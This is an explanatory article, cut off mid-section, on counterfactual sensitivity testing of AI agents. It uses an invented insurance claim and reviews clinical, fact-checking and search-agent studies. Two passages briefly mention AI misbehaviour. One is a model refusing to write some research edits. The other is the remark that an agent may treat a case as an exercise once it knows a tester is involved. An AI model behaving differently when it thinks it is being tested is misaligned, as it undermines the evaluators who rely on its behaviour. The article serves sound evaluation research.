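# Sensitivity tests for AI agents: measuring how one change in the evidence changes the output

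## What the test measures

In a sensitivity test, the tester changes one item of the information a system uses to make a decision, leaves the rest alone, and measures how the decision changes. Economists have used this experimental design to study employers, and software engineers have used it to test programs. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, in which a language model reads documents, calls tools and reaches a decision, because they cannot tell from the decision alone which documents it depended on.

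The example throughout is an invented insurance case in which an agent reads a file and approves or denies a claim for damage to a car. The file holds a policy that expires on 31 December 2025, a photo report, and a garage invoice, which is the only document that gives the date of the damage. The damage date on the invoice is 20 December 2025, and the agent approves the claim. The tester then changes only that date, to 10 January 2026, and runs the agent again. The damage now falls after the policy expired, so an agent that uses the date properly should deny the claim.

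*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system built around a language model, with memory, tools and a loop in which the result of each action feeds the next. Here, an *agent* is a language model that reads evidence, may call tools over several steps, and produces a decision or action. An *evidence item* is one separable piece of what the agent receives or retrieves, such as a document, a tool result or, in the example, the date on the invoice. The *measured output* is the feature of the response that the tester decides in advance to record. In the example, it is approval or denial, not the wording of the letter to the customer. The *edit* is the one deliberate change to the evidence. Runs on the unchanged file make up the *original arm*, and runs on the changed file make up the *edited arm*.

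### The effect

Write Y for the measured output, with Y = 1 for an approval and Y = 0 for a denial. Write E for the evidence item, e for its original value (20 December 2025) and e′ for its edited value (10 January 2026). The effect of the edit is

E[Y | do(E = e′)] − E[Y | do(E = e)]

The letter E has two meanings in this formula. Before a square bracket, it stands for the expected value, which is the average over many runs. Inside do( ), it stands for the evidence item. The vertical bar means "given that", and do(E = e′) means that the tester has set the evidence item to e′, whatever the file held before. Since Y is either 0 or 1, each average is an approval rate. Suppose the agent approves in 18 of 20 runs on the December file and in 3 of 20 on the January file (invented figures). The estimated effect is 0.15 − 0.90 = −0.75, a fall of 75 percentage points in the approval rate. One run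 on each file would not be enough, because the same agent can give different answers to the same evidence.

Some authors subtract the other way round. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of work on agent runs, subtracts the score of a run without a given event from the score of the original run, so an event that helped gets a positive number. Anyone comparing figures across studies has to check which order each study uses.

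### Setting a value and finding it

Comparing past claims in a year of an insurer's logs does not establish that the agent uses the damage date, even if it denied most claims with a date after expiry and approved most of the others. That comparison gives E[Y | E = e′] − E[Y | E = e], which contains no do( ). *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) distinguishes the outcome when a variable happens to have some value from the outcome when somebody sets it to that value.

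Claims with late dates may well differ in other ways. For example, customers whose cover has lapsed might send less paperwork, and the agent might deny claims with little paperwork. The agent would then deny late claims more often even if it never compared a date with a policy. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) states that an observed association differs from a causal effect when an uncontrolled factor, called a confounder, influences both the variable and the outcome. Changing the date by hand removes this problem because the January and December files then have the same paperwork.

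*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives the example of imaginary loan software that uses only income and savings. Older applicants have more of both on average, so the software lends to a larger share of them. However, changing only the age on any single application doesn't change the decision.

Logs can help answer causal questions. In *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022) estimate effects from old runs of scientific simulators by adjusting for the confounders that appear in a diagram of what influences what. Their method is useful when a new run takes hours, but it needs the right diagram, and they concede that nobody can generally verify one. Running the agent again on an edited file is therefore better when that is practical.

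### Responding, and responding correctly

The effect shows whether the output responds to the edit. To judge whether that response is correct, the tester needs a standard from outside the runs, which in the example is the rule that the policy covers damage up to 31 December. An agent that denies the claim in both arms gets the January file right without responding to the date. An agent that denies the claim in December and approves it in January responds strongly to the date but gets both files wrong.

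*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) measures whether a model's treatment recommendations change correctly when a cancer patient's record is edited. Turk specified the correct change for each edit before running any model. For example, if an edit changed a breast tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, drugs that target the HER2 protein should no longer be recommended. A language model compared the recommendations from the two records and gave 1 for the specified change, 0.5 for a partial change or for only acknowledging the new fact, and 0 for no change. The scale has no separate score for a change in the wrong direction, so a low score by itself does not distinguish a model that ignores the edit from one that changes its recommendations incorrectly.

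Turk also scored the same six models on how well their recommendations matched those of a panel of oncologists. The model that matched the panel best came fourth on sensitivity to edits, and the one that matched it worst came first. Turk acknowledges that with only six models, the negative correlation between the rankings could easily be chance (p = 0.36). It still makes sense to measure both, because a system that recommends the same drug combination for every pancreatic cancer will match the experts whenever that combination happens to be right.

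A *flip* is a pair of runs, one from each arm, whose outputs differ. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* that when altered evidence changes an answer, this does not establish that the original answer was wrong. In the insurance case, a sound agent should flip to denial when the evidence is altered, and the December approval still stands.

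The formula doesn't include the agent's stated reasons, so a tester who wants to know whether they mention the date has to measure that separately. The agent might cite the date in both arms while its decision stays the same, or write only about the photographs while its decision changes with the date.

### Evidence, reasoning text and activations

Testers can also change something other than the evidence. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's written reasoning with a thought that contradicts it, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the final answers. In the insurance case, that would mean leaving the invoice alone and inserting a line in the agent's notes saying that the damage occurred in January. If the agent then denies the claim, its decision depends on its notes, but this does not establish that the agent took the date from the invoice or would have noticed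 a different date there.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also study its mechanism by altering its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Editing the evidence requires only the ability to change what the agent reads and record what it does. It therefore shows how the agent's behavior changes with the evidence, but not the mechanism inside the model that produces the change.

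### Where the design comes from

Economists who study discrimination in hiring face a severe version of the problem with the insurer's log. Labour surveys omit much of what an employer sees, so two workers who look alike in the data may look quite different to the person hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by sending nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually four to an advertisement. They randomly assigned each CV a white-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. CVs with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names.

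Each employer received comparable rather than identical CVs, because an employer would notice the same CV under two names. The comparison therefore relies on random assignment over thousands of CVs. Testing an agent is easier because the tester can give it the same file twice, and the agent won't remember the first run.

Bertrand and Mullainathan are careful to distinguish the names they changed from the race those names suggest. Some employers may not have noticed the name, and a name can also suggest social class, though they find little support for class as an explanation of their results. The invoice test needs a similar distinction. The tester changed a date, so the test measures the effect of that change in the text. Calling it the effect of "lapsed cover" is an interpretation, since an agent might balk at any date in 2026 without looking at the policy.

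Galhotra and colleagues applied the design to software with Themis, a tool that generates random inputs for a program, changes one attribute, and counts the inputs for which the output changes. One program they tested predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using a method meant to avoid discrimination by gender. Its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 0.52 percentage points, but switching the gender changed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. The two figures differ because changes in one direction almost cancelled changes in the other. Confounding does not explain the difference, because Themis draws its inputs at random.

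The effect formula is also an average, so it has the same weakness when a tester pools many cases. A study of hundreds of claims should report the share of flips next to the effect. Unlike a deterministic program, an agent will produce some flips even when nothing is edited.

*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2018) describes a debugging method that looks for pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible, where one works and the other fails. Its example is a program that processes rental applications. If two applications differ in a single entry and only one crashes the program, that entry is a likely cause. If they differ in several entries, it is much harder to tell which one is responsible.

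Clark and colleagues' causal test case is the form that most resembles a test of an agent. It consists of a scenario, a starting input, an intervention and the effect that the tester expects, which can be zero. For example, in Covasim, a simulator of COVID-19 epidemics, replacing a vaccine with an age-restricted version should not change the maximum number of doses per person, and the test fails if that number changes. This method suits systems whose right answer nobody knows in advance, because a tester can know which outputs a given change should affect without knowing how many infections the simulator should predict.

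### Why agents are harder to test than a single model call

Clark and colleagues simplify their diagrams by assuming that outputs cannot cause inputs and that one input cannot change another. Both assumptions are reasonable for a simulator whose user sets every parameter before it starts. An agent violates both during a run, because its search query is an output and the documents it retrieves are inputs. For example, a January date on the invoice may lead the agent to check whether the customer renewed. The renewal record then enters the evidence only in the edited arm, so the two arms differ by the agent's search as well as the tester's edit.

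Because the agent chooses what to read, an unchanged output is also ambiguous. The agent may have read the date and disregarded it, or it may never have opened the invoice. A log of tool calls helps to distinguish these cases. In one experiment, for example, Turk gave six models no patient record in the prompt, only a tool that returned one section of the record at a time, so edits to the patient's surgical history could reach a model only through that tool. Five of the six scored better than they had with the whole record in the prompt, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%, although it looked up the patient's procedures about as often as the others did.

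Turk takes this as a sign, but not proof, that GPT-5.4 had the information and failed to act on it. The caution is justified because medical annotators judged 29 of the 49 surgery items they reviewed to be incoherent. A model that sensibly keeps its recommendation when a record stops making sense scores zero under Turk's rule.

An edit to one item can affect an agent's later steps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies a search agent by deleting one of the ten documents it sees at some step and rerunning it from that point, with everything earlier copied from the log. The paper attributes any change in the agent's behavior to the missing document, which is valid only to the extent that the agent would have repeated its original run if nothing had been deleted. The measured difference is a total effect, because it includes every later search that the deletion changed. The direct effect, measured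 with the later steps held fixed, may be much smaller.

Systems outside the agent also react. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers an agent that manages a communications network by issuing commands and receiving performance figures. Determining what a different instruction would have led to requires working out both the agent's new commands and the network's response to them. Studies of text generation alone leave out the network's response. The insurance agent has the same problem once it can write to the garage to confirm the date. If the garage replies "20 December" in the edited arm, its reply undoes the edit.

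## Defining the output and the change to expect

The insurance test records approval or denial, which is easy to compare between arms. The same run also produces a series of tool calls, a letter to the customer, and perhaps an amount to pay. An edit can change some of these and not others, so a finding that the agent "did not respond" applies only to the output the tester recorded.

### Decisions and graded outcomes

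If the output is a choice between fixed answers, it can be scored without interpretation. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, gave three commercial models the titles and abstracts of 250 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the outcome it was mainly designed to test. The models had to answer only POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, so a program could score the answers by exact match. In every condition, at least 97.2% of answers followed this format.

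This format registers a change only when the answer reverses. An agent that goes from near certainty to serious doubt about a claim but still approves it produces the same recorded output. The format also allows no answer outside the list, so a model that detected something odd about an edited abstract could only pick one of the two words or break the format. Windisch did not test whether the models would abstain if they could.

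Pass/fail outcomes can also miss a decline in the agent's output, because a run that already fails cannot score lower. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied 499 tasks in which a coding agent reads a description of a software problem and names the files that need changing. The agent passes only if its list contains every file the real fix touched. Recall, the graded alternative, is the share of those files on the list. If the fix touched four files and an intervention reduces the number the agent finds from two to one, recall falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the pass/fail score stays at 0.

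In the study by He and colleagues, recall could change on 98.6% of the tasks, but pass/fail could change on only 73.2%. They attribute the gap to runs that already fail and so cannot fall further. Recall was also more sensitive, with an effect 2.5 times its standard deviation, compared with 1.6 times for pass/fail.

An output measure may stay the same even when it has room to change. With recall, every estimated effect was exactly zero in 22.9% of the runs that He and colleagues analysed step by step. Recall also ignores wrong files on the list, so an agent that reacted to an edit by naming many extra files would score the same or even higher. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of named files that are correct, would also reflect the extra files, and its sensitivity (2.2) lay between the other two.

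In the insurance case, a graded output would be the amount the agent offers to pay. That would be useful for an edit to the repair costs, but it adds little for an edit to the damage date, because if the policy has expired, the agent can only approve or deny the claim.

### Tool calls

An agent's actions can change even when its decision stays the same. If the January date leads the insurance agent to a renewal record, the agent may correctly approve the claim in both arms. Only the log of tool calls would then show that it acted on the date.

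The tester has to choose how much detail to compare in each tool call. Comparing only tool names would miss an agent that uses the right tool to open the wrong customer's file, but comparing the full text would count two wordings of the same search as different actions. He et al. use an intermediate level of detail when they check how much an agent's next action varies, recording the tool and its target, such as a particular file.

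Even at that level, actions vary without any edit. He and colleagues restarted their agent several times from each of ten recorded points, and the next action varied at five of them. A changed tool call in a single edited run is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

### The probability of an answer

Some models expose the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment). A tester can then compare the probability of "approve" in the two arms. It might fall from 0.95 to 0.70 (invented figures) while the decision stays the same.

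Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, used this output, among others, in an experiment that put absurd treatments into medical evidence. Their models chose between four labels: Higher, Lower, No Difference and Uncertain. Since a label can take several tokens, they added the log probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a label a made of tokens w₁ to wₖ,

log p(a | x) = log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log p(wₖ | x, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

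They then divided p(a | x) by its sum over all four labels, so that the results add up to 1. Without any trial reports in the prompt, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct spread its probability across the labels. With the reports, it put nearly all of the probability on one label and almost none on "Uncertain" before it had written any text.

An agent decides after reasoning and making tool calls, so a probability taken before these steps may have little to do with its decision. Measuring after the reasoning is also a problem, because the answer is usually settled by then. Mo and colleagues found that the median probability of the chosen label after reasoning was above 0.9, even when the model was prompted to be sceptical. Windisch left token probabilities out of the analysis because the three vendors did not consistently offer comparable figures.

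### Free text and judge models

Free text can contain caveats, warnings and partial changes that a fixed choice excludes. The choice of format can also change the result. Mo and colleagues asked models the same questions in both formats. When no trial reports were supplied, the models expressed uncertainty less often in free text than in the fixed-choice format, where "Uncertain" was an option. In one free-text case, they asked GPT-5-mini whether sarin, a nerve agent, improved patients' health more than support for self-management. The model answered that there was no difference and described measurements from both groups, although the prompt contained no study.

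Researchers then have to turn the prose into something countable, and they often use a second language model, called a *judge*, to do this. Mo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign each free-text answer one of the four labels, and they checked 70 of its labels against human ones. It matched the human label for 92.86% of those answers. However, it matched only 10 of the 13 that humans had labelled "Uncertain", and the study's main finding depends on that label.

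The same judge also decided whether a model's reasoning showed any awareness that a treatment was implausible. It agreed with the humans on 90% of another 70 responses, but found only 14 of the 19 that showed this awareness implicitly. Both samples are small, but in each the judge undercounted caution, which would make the models look more credulous than they were. A tester should therefore check a judge's accuracy on the category that matters most, as well as overall.

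A judge's verdict also depends on what it is shown. He et al. asked a judge model to pick the step in a coding run that deserved the blame. In one condition they showed it the whole run and the result, and in the other only the first 60% of the run, without the result. With the full view, it picked a later step in 59 of 70 runs, and the average shift was 0.54 of the run's length. Part of this shift comes from the design, since a judge cannot pick a step it has not been shown. But if the judge picked steps at random, the average shift would be only about 0.2.

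In a sensitivity test, the judge should get the same kinds of material from both arms. If it scores each output separately, that material should not reveal which arm the output came from.

### Writing down the expected change

Windisch's experiment distinguishes the expected change in a model's answer from any change at all. Windisch edited each abstract so that a successful trial appeared to have failed, or the reverse, and set the expected label in advance as the opposite of the original. The two measures are the share of trials on which the model's answer changed and the share of edited abstracts on which it gave the expected label.

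Like an insurance agent that denies every claim, a model that wrongly labels a successful trial NEGATIVE both before and after the edit gives the expected label without responding to the edit. Such cases were rare here because the models classified 96% to 97% of the original abstracts correctly. They gave the expected label for 96% to 99% of the edited ones. If an agent often gets the original cases wrong, the rate at which it gives the expected label could differ greatly from the rate at which it changes its label as expected.

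Writing down the expected change before any run keeps the tester from inventing an explanation to fit the result. Without a written expectation, the tester could decide that the insurance agent used the date if it denies the January claim, allowed for a late invoice if it approves, or was being careful if it asks for more documents. Each reading is plausible, but a test that accepts all of them cannot fail. The tester should record the direction of the expected change, what earns partial credit, and which outputs should stay the same. In the insurance case, the decision should change to denial, but the agent's assessment of the damage in the photographs should not change.

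The drawback is that the tester has to apply the rule even when the outputs reveal a mistake in it. Turk fixed the rules this way in a study of cancer recommendations and acknowledges that they do not distinguish a model that failed to respond from one that sensibly refused to.

### The Causal Sensitivity Score

Turk started from 224 tumour-board cases, the kind of records that specialists discuss to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The twelve possible edits fall into five families: changing the value of a biomarker (a molecular feature of the tumour that guides the choice of drugs), removing a biomarker, recording that an earlier treatment failed, changing the surgical history, and changing the stage of the cancer.

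Turk's catalogue matched 862 pairs of a record and a suitable edit. Turk dropped 73 of them because the editing program found nothing to change, which left 789 edited records for each of six models. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of the judge's ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, given here as a percentage.

| Model | All edits | All edits, rated by Claude Opus | Surgery edits, whole record in prompt | Surgery edits, record read through a tool |
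|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43.9 | 39.1 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 | 42.7 | 35.9 | 6.5 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The two surgery columns cover a matched set of 100 edits. Over all 306 surgery edits, no model scored above 17.2%.

The rank correlation between this score and agreement with the oncologists' panel was −0.49, which may be due to chance because there were so few models. But a model can match the panel fairly well and still respond poorly to edits, as GPT-5.4 did when it ranked in the upper middle of the field for matching the panel and last for sensitivity.

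GPT-5.4's last place is less secure because much of its gap from fifth place came from the choice of judge. GPT-5.4 rated the other five models, and Claude Opus rated GPT-5.4 so that no model would grade itself. When Turk had Opus rate everything, the scores of the other five fell by 4.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The order stayed the same, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and fifth place shrank from 8.5 points to 2.7.

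Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.61 to 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three medical professionals also rated a sample of 100 responses, and the judge's score exactly matched the majority's in 69. Most disagreements were over whether a response should score 0 or 0.5. These disagreements matter most for the surgery edits, where partial credit makes up much of every model's score.

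Giving half credit for partial changes also affects how to read the gains from tool use. When GPT-5 looked up the record through a tool instead of receiving it whole, its score on the surgery edits rose from 6.5% to 23.5%. Fully correct changes rose from 2 to 8 in 100, and partial ones from 9 to 31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most fully correct changes of any model with the tool, with only 14. GPT-5.4's average stayed the same, but nine of its cases improved and six got worse.

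It is unknown how much of that movement is ordinary variation, because Turk did not rerun the unedited records to see how much the recommendations change by themselves. Turk's account of the computing budget lists one answer per model for each unedited record, and the answers for two of the models came from earlier work. The lack of reruns matters little for the very low surgery scores, because a random change earns credit only if it goes in the specified direction. It matters more for the ranking of GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, which are within 1.2 points of each other.

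### Surgery edits that contradict the record

Suppose an edit deletes the entry for an operation, but notes from later visits still describe the patient as "post-op". A careful doctor would conclude that the entry was missing and keep the same advice. A model that did the same would score 0 under Turk's rule. Other edits added an operation meant to cure the cancer to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that disregarded such an entry would also score 0.

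Turk answers this objection by setting aside the 29 of 49 human-rated surgery items that at least one annotator called medically incoherent and looking at the remaining 20. If incoherence had lowered the scores, removing those items should have raised them, but for five of the six models the scores stayed the same or fell.

The reply is partly convincing, but the 20 items cover six models, with one to five items each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure is based on only one. The human raters also gave Grok an average of 0.4 on its five coherent items, while the judge gave 0.1. The annotators flagged scenarios that made no medical sense, which is a different fault from a deletion that leaves traces elsewhere in the record. Turk leaves an audit of such traces to future work.

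Nobody knows how many of the 306 edits gave a competent reader good reason to change the advice, so the surgery result does not establish what Turk calls a universal safety blind spot. If the rest of the record still implied surgery, a model was probably right to keep its advice.

Turk plans to exclude patients with metastatic cancer from the edits that insert an operation, and to give a score of 0.5 to a model that keeps its recommendations and says the inserted scenario is incoherent. The second revision would improve the definition of the expected change, although half credit seems low for what may be the best available answer.

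### When following the evidence is in dispute

Turk's difficulty comes from faulty edits. Mo and colleagues made their edits absurd on purpose, and in their experiment people can reasonably disagree about the right response even when an edit worked as intended.

The study used 203 medical questions, each asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each question came with an answer from expert reviewers and, on average, about two reports of randomised trials. The study asked GPT-5-mini to write four versions of each question, replacing every mention of the treatment in the question and the reports but leaving the results unchanged. The four replacements were a made-up word, a real but unsuitable treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, and a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. GPT-5-mini refused to write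 the toxic version in three cases, which left 809 edited questions to put to nine models.

Because the results stay the same, a model that only reports what the trials found should give its original answer, while one that finds the treatment implausible should change its answer to "Uncertain". Mo and colleagues measured how often each happened, and they caution that agreeing with the original answer more often is not necessarily better.

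With the trial reports in the prompt, the models answered much as they had before the edit, whether the treatment was a made-up word or a poison. Without the reports, they chose "Uncertain" more often for the edited questions, so they could recognize to some extent that the treatments were doubtful. With the reports, up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances gave no sign that the models had noticed a problem.

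This is arguably correct. The task is to answer given the articles, and a reader who reports their findings accurately has done that. Windisch scored models this way, counting them right when they followed false results. A made-up word could also be the name of a new drug. Some of the absurdity is superficial, too. One edited question replaced the treatment with "ladder", and the model's answer describes the ladder as starting HIV therapy on the day of the test. Reading "ladder" as the name of a treatment programme is reasonable in that context.

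On the other hand, a reversed trial result is at least plausible, while a trial showing that heroin improves health ought to make any clinician question it. People who ask a chatbot medical questions may also act on the answers. Mo and colleagues lean towards this view, but they decline to say how models should respond to all such evidence.

Much of the disagreement is about what the model was asked to do, and one of the paper's prompts largely settles that question. It tells the model to question the plausibility of the claims and to lean towards "Uncertain" if the evidence appears implausible, so accepting a bowling ball as a treatment is hard to justify. Yet the average increase in "Uncertain" answers was below 13 percentage points for every model, which is stronger evidence of a fault than the results with the plain prompt.

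"Uncertain" is an imperfect output because it doesn't show whether the model gave a warning. GPT-5-mini was asked, without any reports, whether oleander toxin affects hospital deaths. It chose "Uncertain" because it had no data, and it did not mention that the substance is a poison. A tester who cares about warnings has to record them separately.

Asking separately what the trials report and whether anyone should use the treatment would remove most of the dispute. When a poison replaces a working drug, the first answer should stay the same and the second should change to no.

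## Changing one piece of evidence and nothing else

The expected change is valid only if the edit alters one fact and leaves the others alone. This is harder to do in a file of documents than in a simulator with separate settings, because several documents can mention the same fact and a reader can infer it from other documents. The incoherent surgery edits in Turk's study illustrate the problem.

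### Kinds of edit

The table gives one edit of each common kind for the insurance file, with the question it answers.

| Edit | In the insurance file | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the damage date from the invoice | Does the decision depend on having this item at all? |
| Replace a value | Change 20 December 2025 to 10 January 2026 | Does the decision follow what the item states? |
| Negate | Write that the damage did *not* occur on 20 December | Does the agent distinguish a statement from its denial? |
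| Relabel the source | Attribute the invoice to the customer instead of the garage | Does it matter who supplied the information? |
| Reorder | Put the invoice before the photo report | Does position matter when the content is the same? |
| Paraphrase | Write "five days before Christmas 2025" | Does wording matter when the meaning is the same? |

Deletion is the easiest edit, but its result can be hard to interpret. If the date of the damage is deleted, nobody can tell whether the policy covered the damage, so a sound agent should ask for the date. A test that records only approval or denial can't record that response. Deletion also shortens the file and may leave a visible gap, and the agent might react to either. The tester can fill the gap with neutral text of the same length.

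Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used deletions to test agents that answer questions by searching and reading passages. In one case, one passage is about Mara Lin founding a museum and another gives her birthplace as Bellhaven. When the birthplace passage is deleted, the correct response is that the evidence does not give the founder's birthplace. One agent still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the museum passage. This is puzzling because the names appear to be invented, so an agent starting afresh on the edited passages would have no way to know the birthplace. A tester who gets such a result should check whether the deleted text reached the agent by another route, such as notes from an earlier run.

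Replacing a value keeps the length about the same and usually leaves the question answerable. In another case from Meng and colleagues, which closely resembles the insurance test, three clinics opened in 2018 and two more in December 2019, and the question is how many had opened by the end of 2019. Moving the later openings to January 2020 should change the answer from five to three. The edit works because nothing else in the passages depends on when those two clinics opened. In a longer file, the new value may contradict other items.

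Negating a fact may not establish the true value. If the damage did not occur on 20 December, it may have occurred on the 19th, so the agent should ask for the date before it denies the claim. Relabelling the source leaves the facts unchanged, but the tester has to decide beforehand how much less a customer's own invoice should count than a garage's.

Reordering and paraphrasing usually shouldn't change the output, although models can be sensitive to both. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) put the evidence after the question in one fact-checking prompt because earlier work had found that models rely more on what they already know with that order.

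### How an edit can mislead

An edit can change the wording of a file without changing the fact that matters. Suppose the tester asks a language model to rewrite the invoice so that the damage falls after the policy expired, and the model writes "damage reported on 10 January 2026". Damage reported in January may have happened in December, before the policy expired, so the policy may still cover it. If the agent approves the claim, the tester might conclude that it ignores dates, even though it read the invoice correctly.

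After the edit, another document may still imply the old value. For example, if the photo report is dated 22 December 2025, the damage must have happened by then, but the edited file now gives a later date for it. An agent that trusts the photographs and approves the claim has made a reasonable choice, but its output is the same as that of an agent that never compares dates.

Implausible edits can produce the opposite error, where the agent gives the expected output for the wrong reason. Suppose the garage issued the invoice on 23 December 2025, and the tester moves the date of the damage but not the invoice date. The garage now appears to have billed for the damage 18 days before it happened. The agent may deny the claim because the invoice looks forged, without checking when the policy expired.

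Some of the edits in the fact-checking study are implausible in this way. One changes a report about American strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen in 2025 so that the strikes happen in Oman in 2026, during "President Joe Biden's second term". A model could reject this passage based on information about the strikes, or based only on the fact that Biden had no second term.

Even a consistent and believable file can mislead if the agent fills in missing facts. The insurance file does not mention a renewal, which makes no difference when the damage date is in December. With a January date, the agent may assume that a customer who makes a claim must have renewed, and approve the claim. The edit has then changed both the damage date and what the agent assumes about the customer's cover.

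### Facts the model fills in

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this problem in simulations of shoppers. They tested 40 grocery products at eleven prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. GPT-4o mini played a customer looking at the product in a shop.

In some prompts, the model had to fill in a missing fact, such as what the customer had paid last time. Today's price cannot affect a past purchase, but the model gave higher past prices when the current price was higher. It also gave more days until the product expired and a higher price for a competing product.

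Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy the product, collecting 50 answers for each product at each price. They also asked similar questions of 991 people, recruited to represent the US population. The people bought less as the price rose. The model's purchase rate first rose with the price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

The model's assumptions are reasonable for someone who only observes a price, since expensive products often have expensive competitors, but they are wrong for an experiment that changes one price and holds everything else constant. They could explain the strange demand curve, because a shopper who thinks competing products also cost more has less reason to reject this one. The evidence does not prove this, since the filled-in facts came from separate prompts.

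One remedy is to state the missing facts in the prompt. Giving the simulated customers demographic details brought the curve closer to the human one, but a gap remained. Gui and Toubia also warn that adding a fact draws attention to it. If the prompt gives a competitor's price, that price affects the model's answer, even though many real shoppers would never have looked at it.

They recommend telling the model how the experiment is designed, which they call unblinding. They report that this improved the simulations for every model they tested.

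Unblinding suits a simulation meant to predict how people would respond to a price. It is less suitable for testing an agent, because it gives the agent information it would not have in ordinary work. An AI agent that handles insurance claims may treat a claim as an exercise if it knows a tester chose the damage date.

It would be better to add a line to both versions of the file saying that the customer has not renewed. This could draw the agent's attention to the expiry date, so the tester should also run both versions without the line. Alternatively, the tester could use the fill-in method and ask the agent in separate runs, once with each date, whether the customer has renewed.

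The agent's guess about renewal is a problem if the test is meant to show whether it applies the expiry date, because the guess makes that hard to tell. But the guess is part of the agent's behavior if the tester wants to know how it handles January claims.

### Placebo edits and other controls

A *placebo edit* is similar in size and form to the edit being tested but should leave the output unchanged. In the insurance case, the tester could change the damage date from 20 to 28 December, when the policy is still in force. Suppose the agent approves 90% of runs on the original file, 84% with the placebo and 15% with the January date (invented figures). The January edit lowers approvals by 75 percentage points and the placebo lowers them by 6. The difference of 69 points is the effect of changing the damage from covered to uncovered, provided that both edits disturb the agent equally in other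 ways.

A placebo is most useful when it shares the suspected fault of the real edit. If the invoice is dated 23 December, a damage date of 28 December is impossible for the same reason as the January date, because the damage would come after the invoice, but the policy still covers it. If the agent denies this claim too, it may be reacting to the impossible order of the dates, so its denial of the January claim is weak evidence that it checked the policy.

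A *reverse edit* makes the opposite change. The tester takes a genuine January claim that the agent denies and changes the damage date to December, which should turn the denial into an approval. An agent that denies any file that looks odd would pass the original test but fail this one. Windisch's edits to trial abstracts went in both directions.

The tester should also write the same edit in several ways, such as "10 January 2026" and "the second Saturday of January 2026". If the agent denies the claim with the first wording and approves it with the second, the result depends on how the date is written. Averaging the two results would hide this, so the tester should report each wording separately.

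### How agents did on six kinds of edit

Meng and colleagues tested agents on edits that should change the answer and on edits that should not. They used six kinds of edit, with 300 pairs of original and edited evidence for each kind. They decided on the required response before comparing the agents' answers. All the agents came from one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The new training method in the table assigns credit to individual decisions by restarting the agent at some of them and trying an alternative. The other column shows conventional reinforcement learning without restarts. Each figure is an average over eight separately trained agents.

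| Edit | Required response | New method | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant insertion | Same answer | 93.83% | 91.04% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 92.21% | 85.58% |
| Deletion | Answer from other evidence, or say the evidence is insufficient | 74.83% | 63.46% |
| Changed value | Follow the new text | 71.00% | 60.96% |
| Changed relation | Follow the new text | 69.38% | 58.83% |
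| Changed scope | Follow the new text | 62.25% | 50.58% |

The new method's success rate averaged 69.36% across the four kinds of edit that change the meaning. An agent that always kept its original answer could score well on the first two rows but would fail on most of the rest, so a tester needs both groups. The two training methods differ by less than 3 points on irrelevant insertions, a form of placebo edit, and by 10 to 12 points on the edits that change the meaning.

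The 7.79% failure rate on paraphrases can be higher than the flip rate, because success required the same supported answer on both versions. An agent that gave the same wrong answer twice also failed.

On the other edits, some agents failed by keeping the old answer and others by changing to a wrong one. In one scope edit, "None of the six sensors passed calibration" became "Not all of the six sensors passed calibration", and the question was whether none had passed. The agent trained with the new method answered that some sensors had passed. The edited sentence does not strictly establish that, and Meng and colleagues attribute the mistake to a lack of logical competence. But in ordinary English, "not all passed" usually suggests that some did, and many people would give the same answer. The low score for scope edits may therefore partly reflect a strict standard.

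Faulty edits may account for some failures too. The human review that Meng and colleagues describe covers the agents' answers, not the edited passages.

### Human checks of the edited evidence

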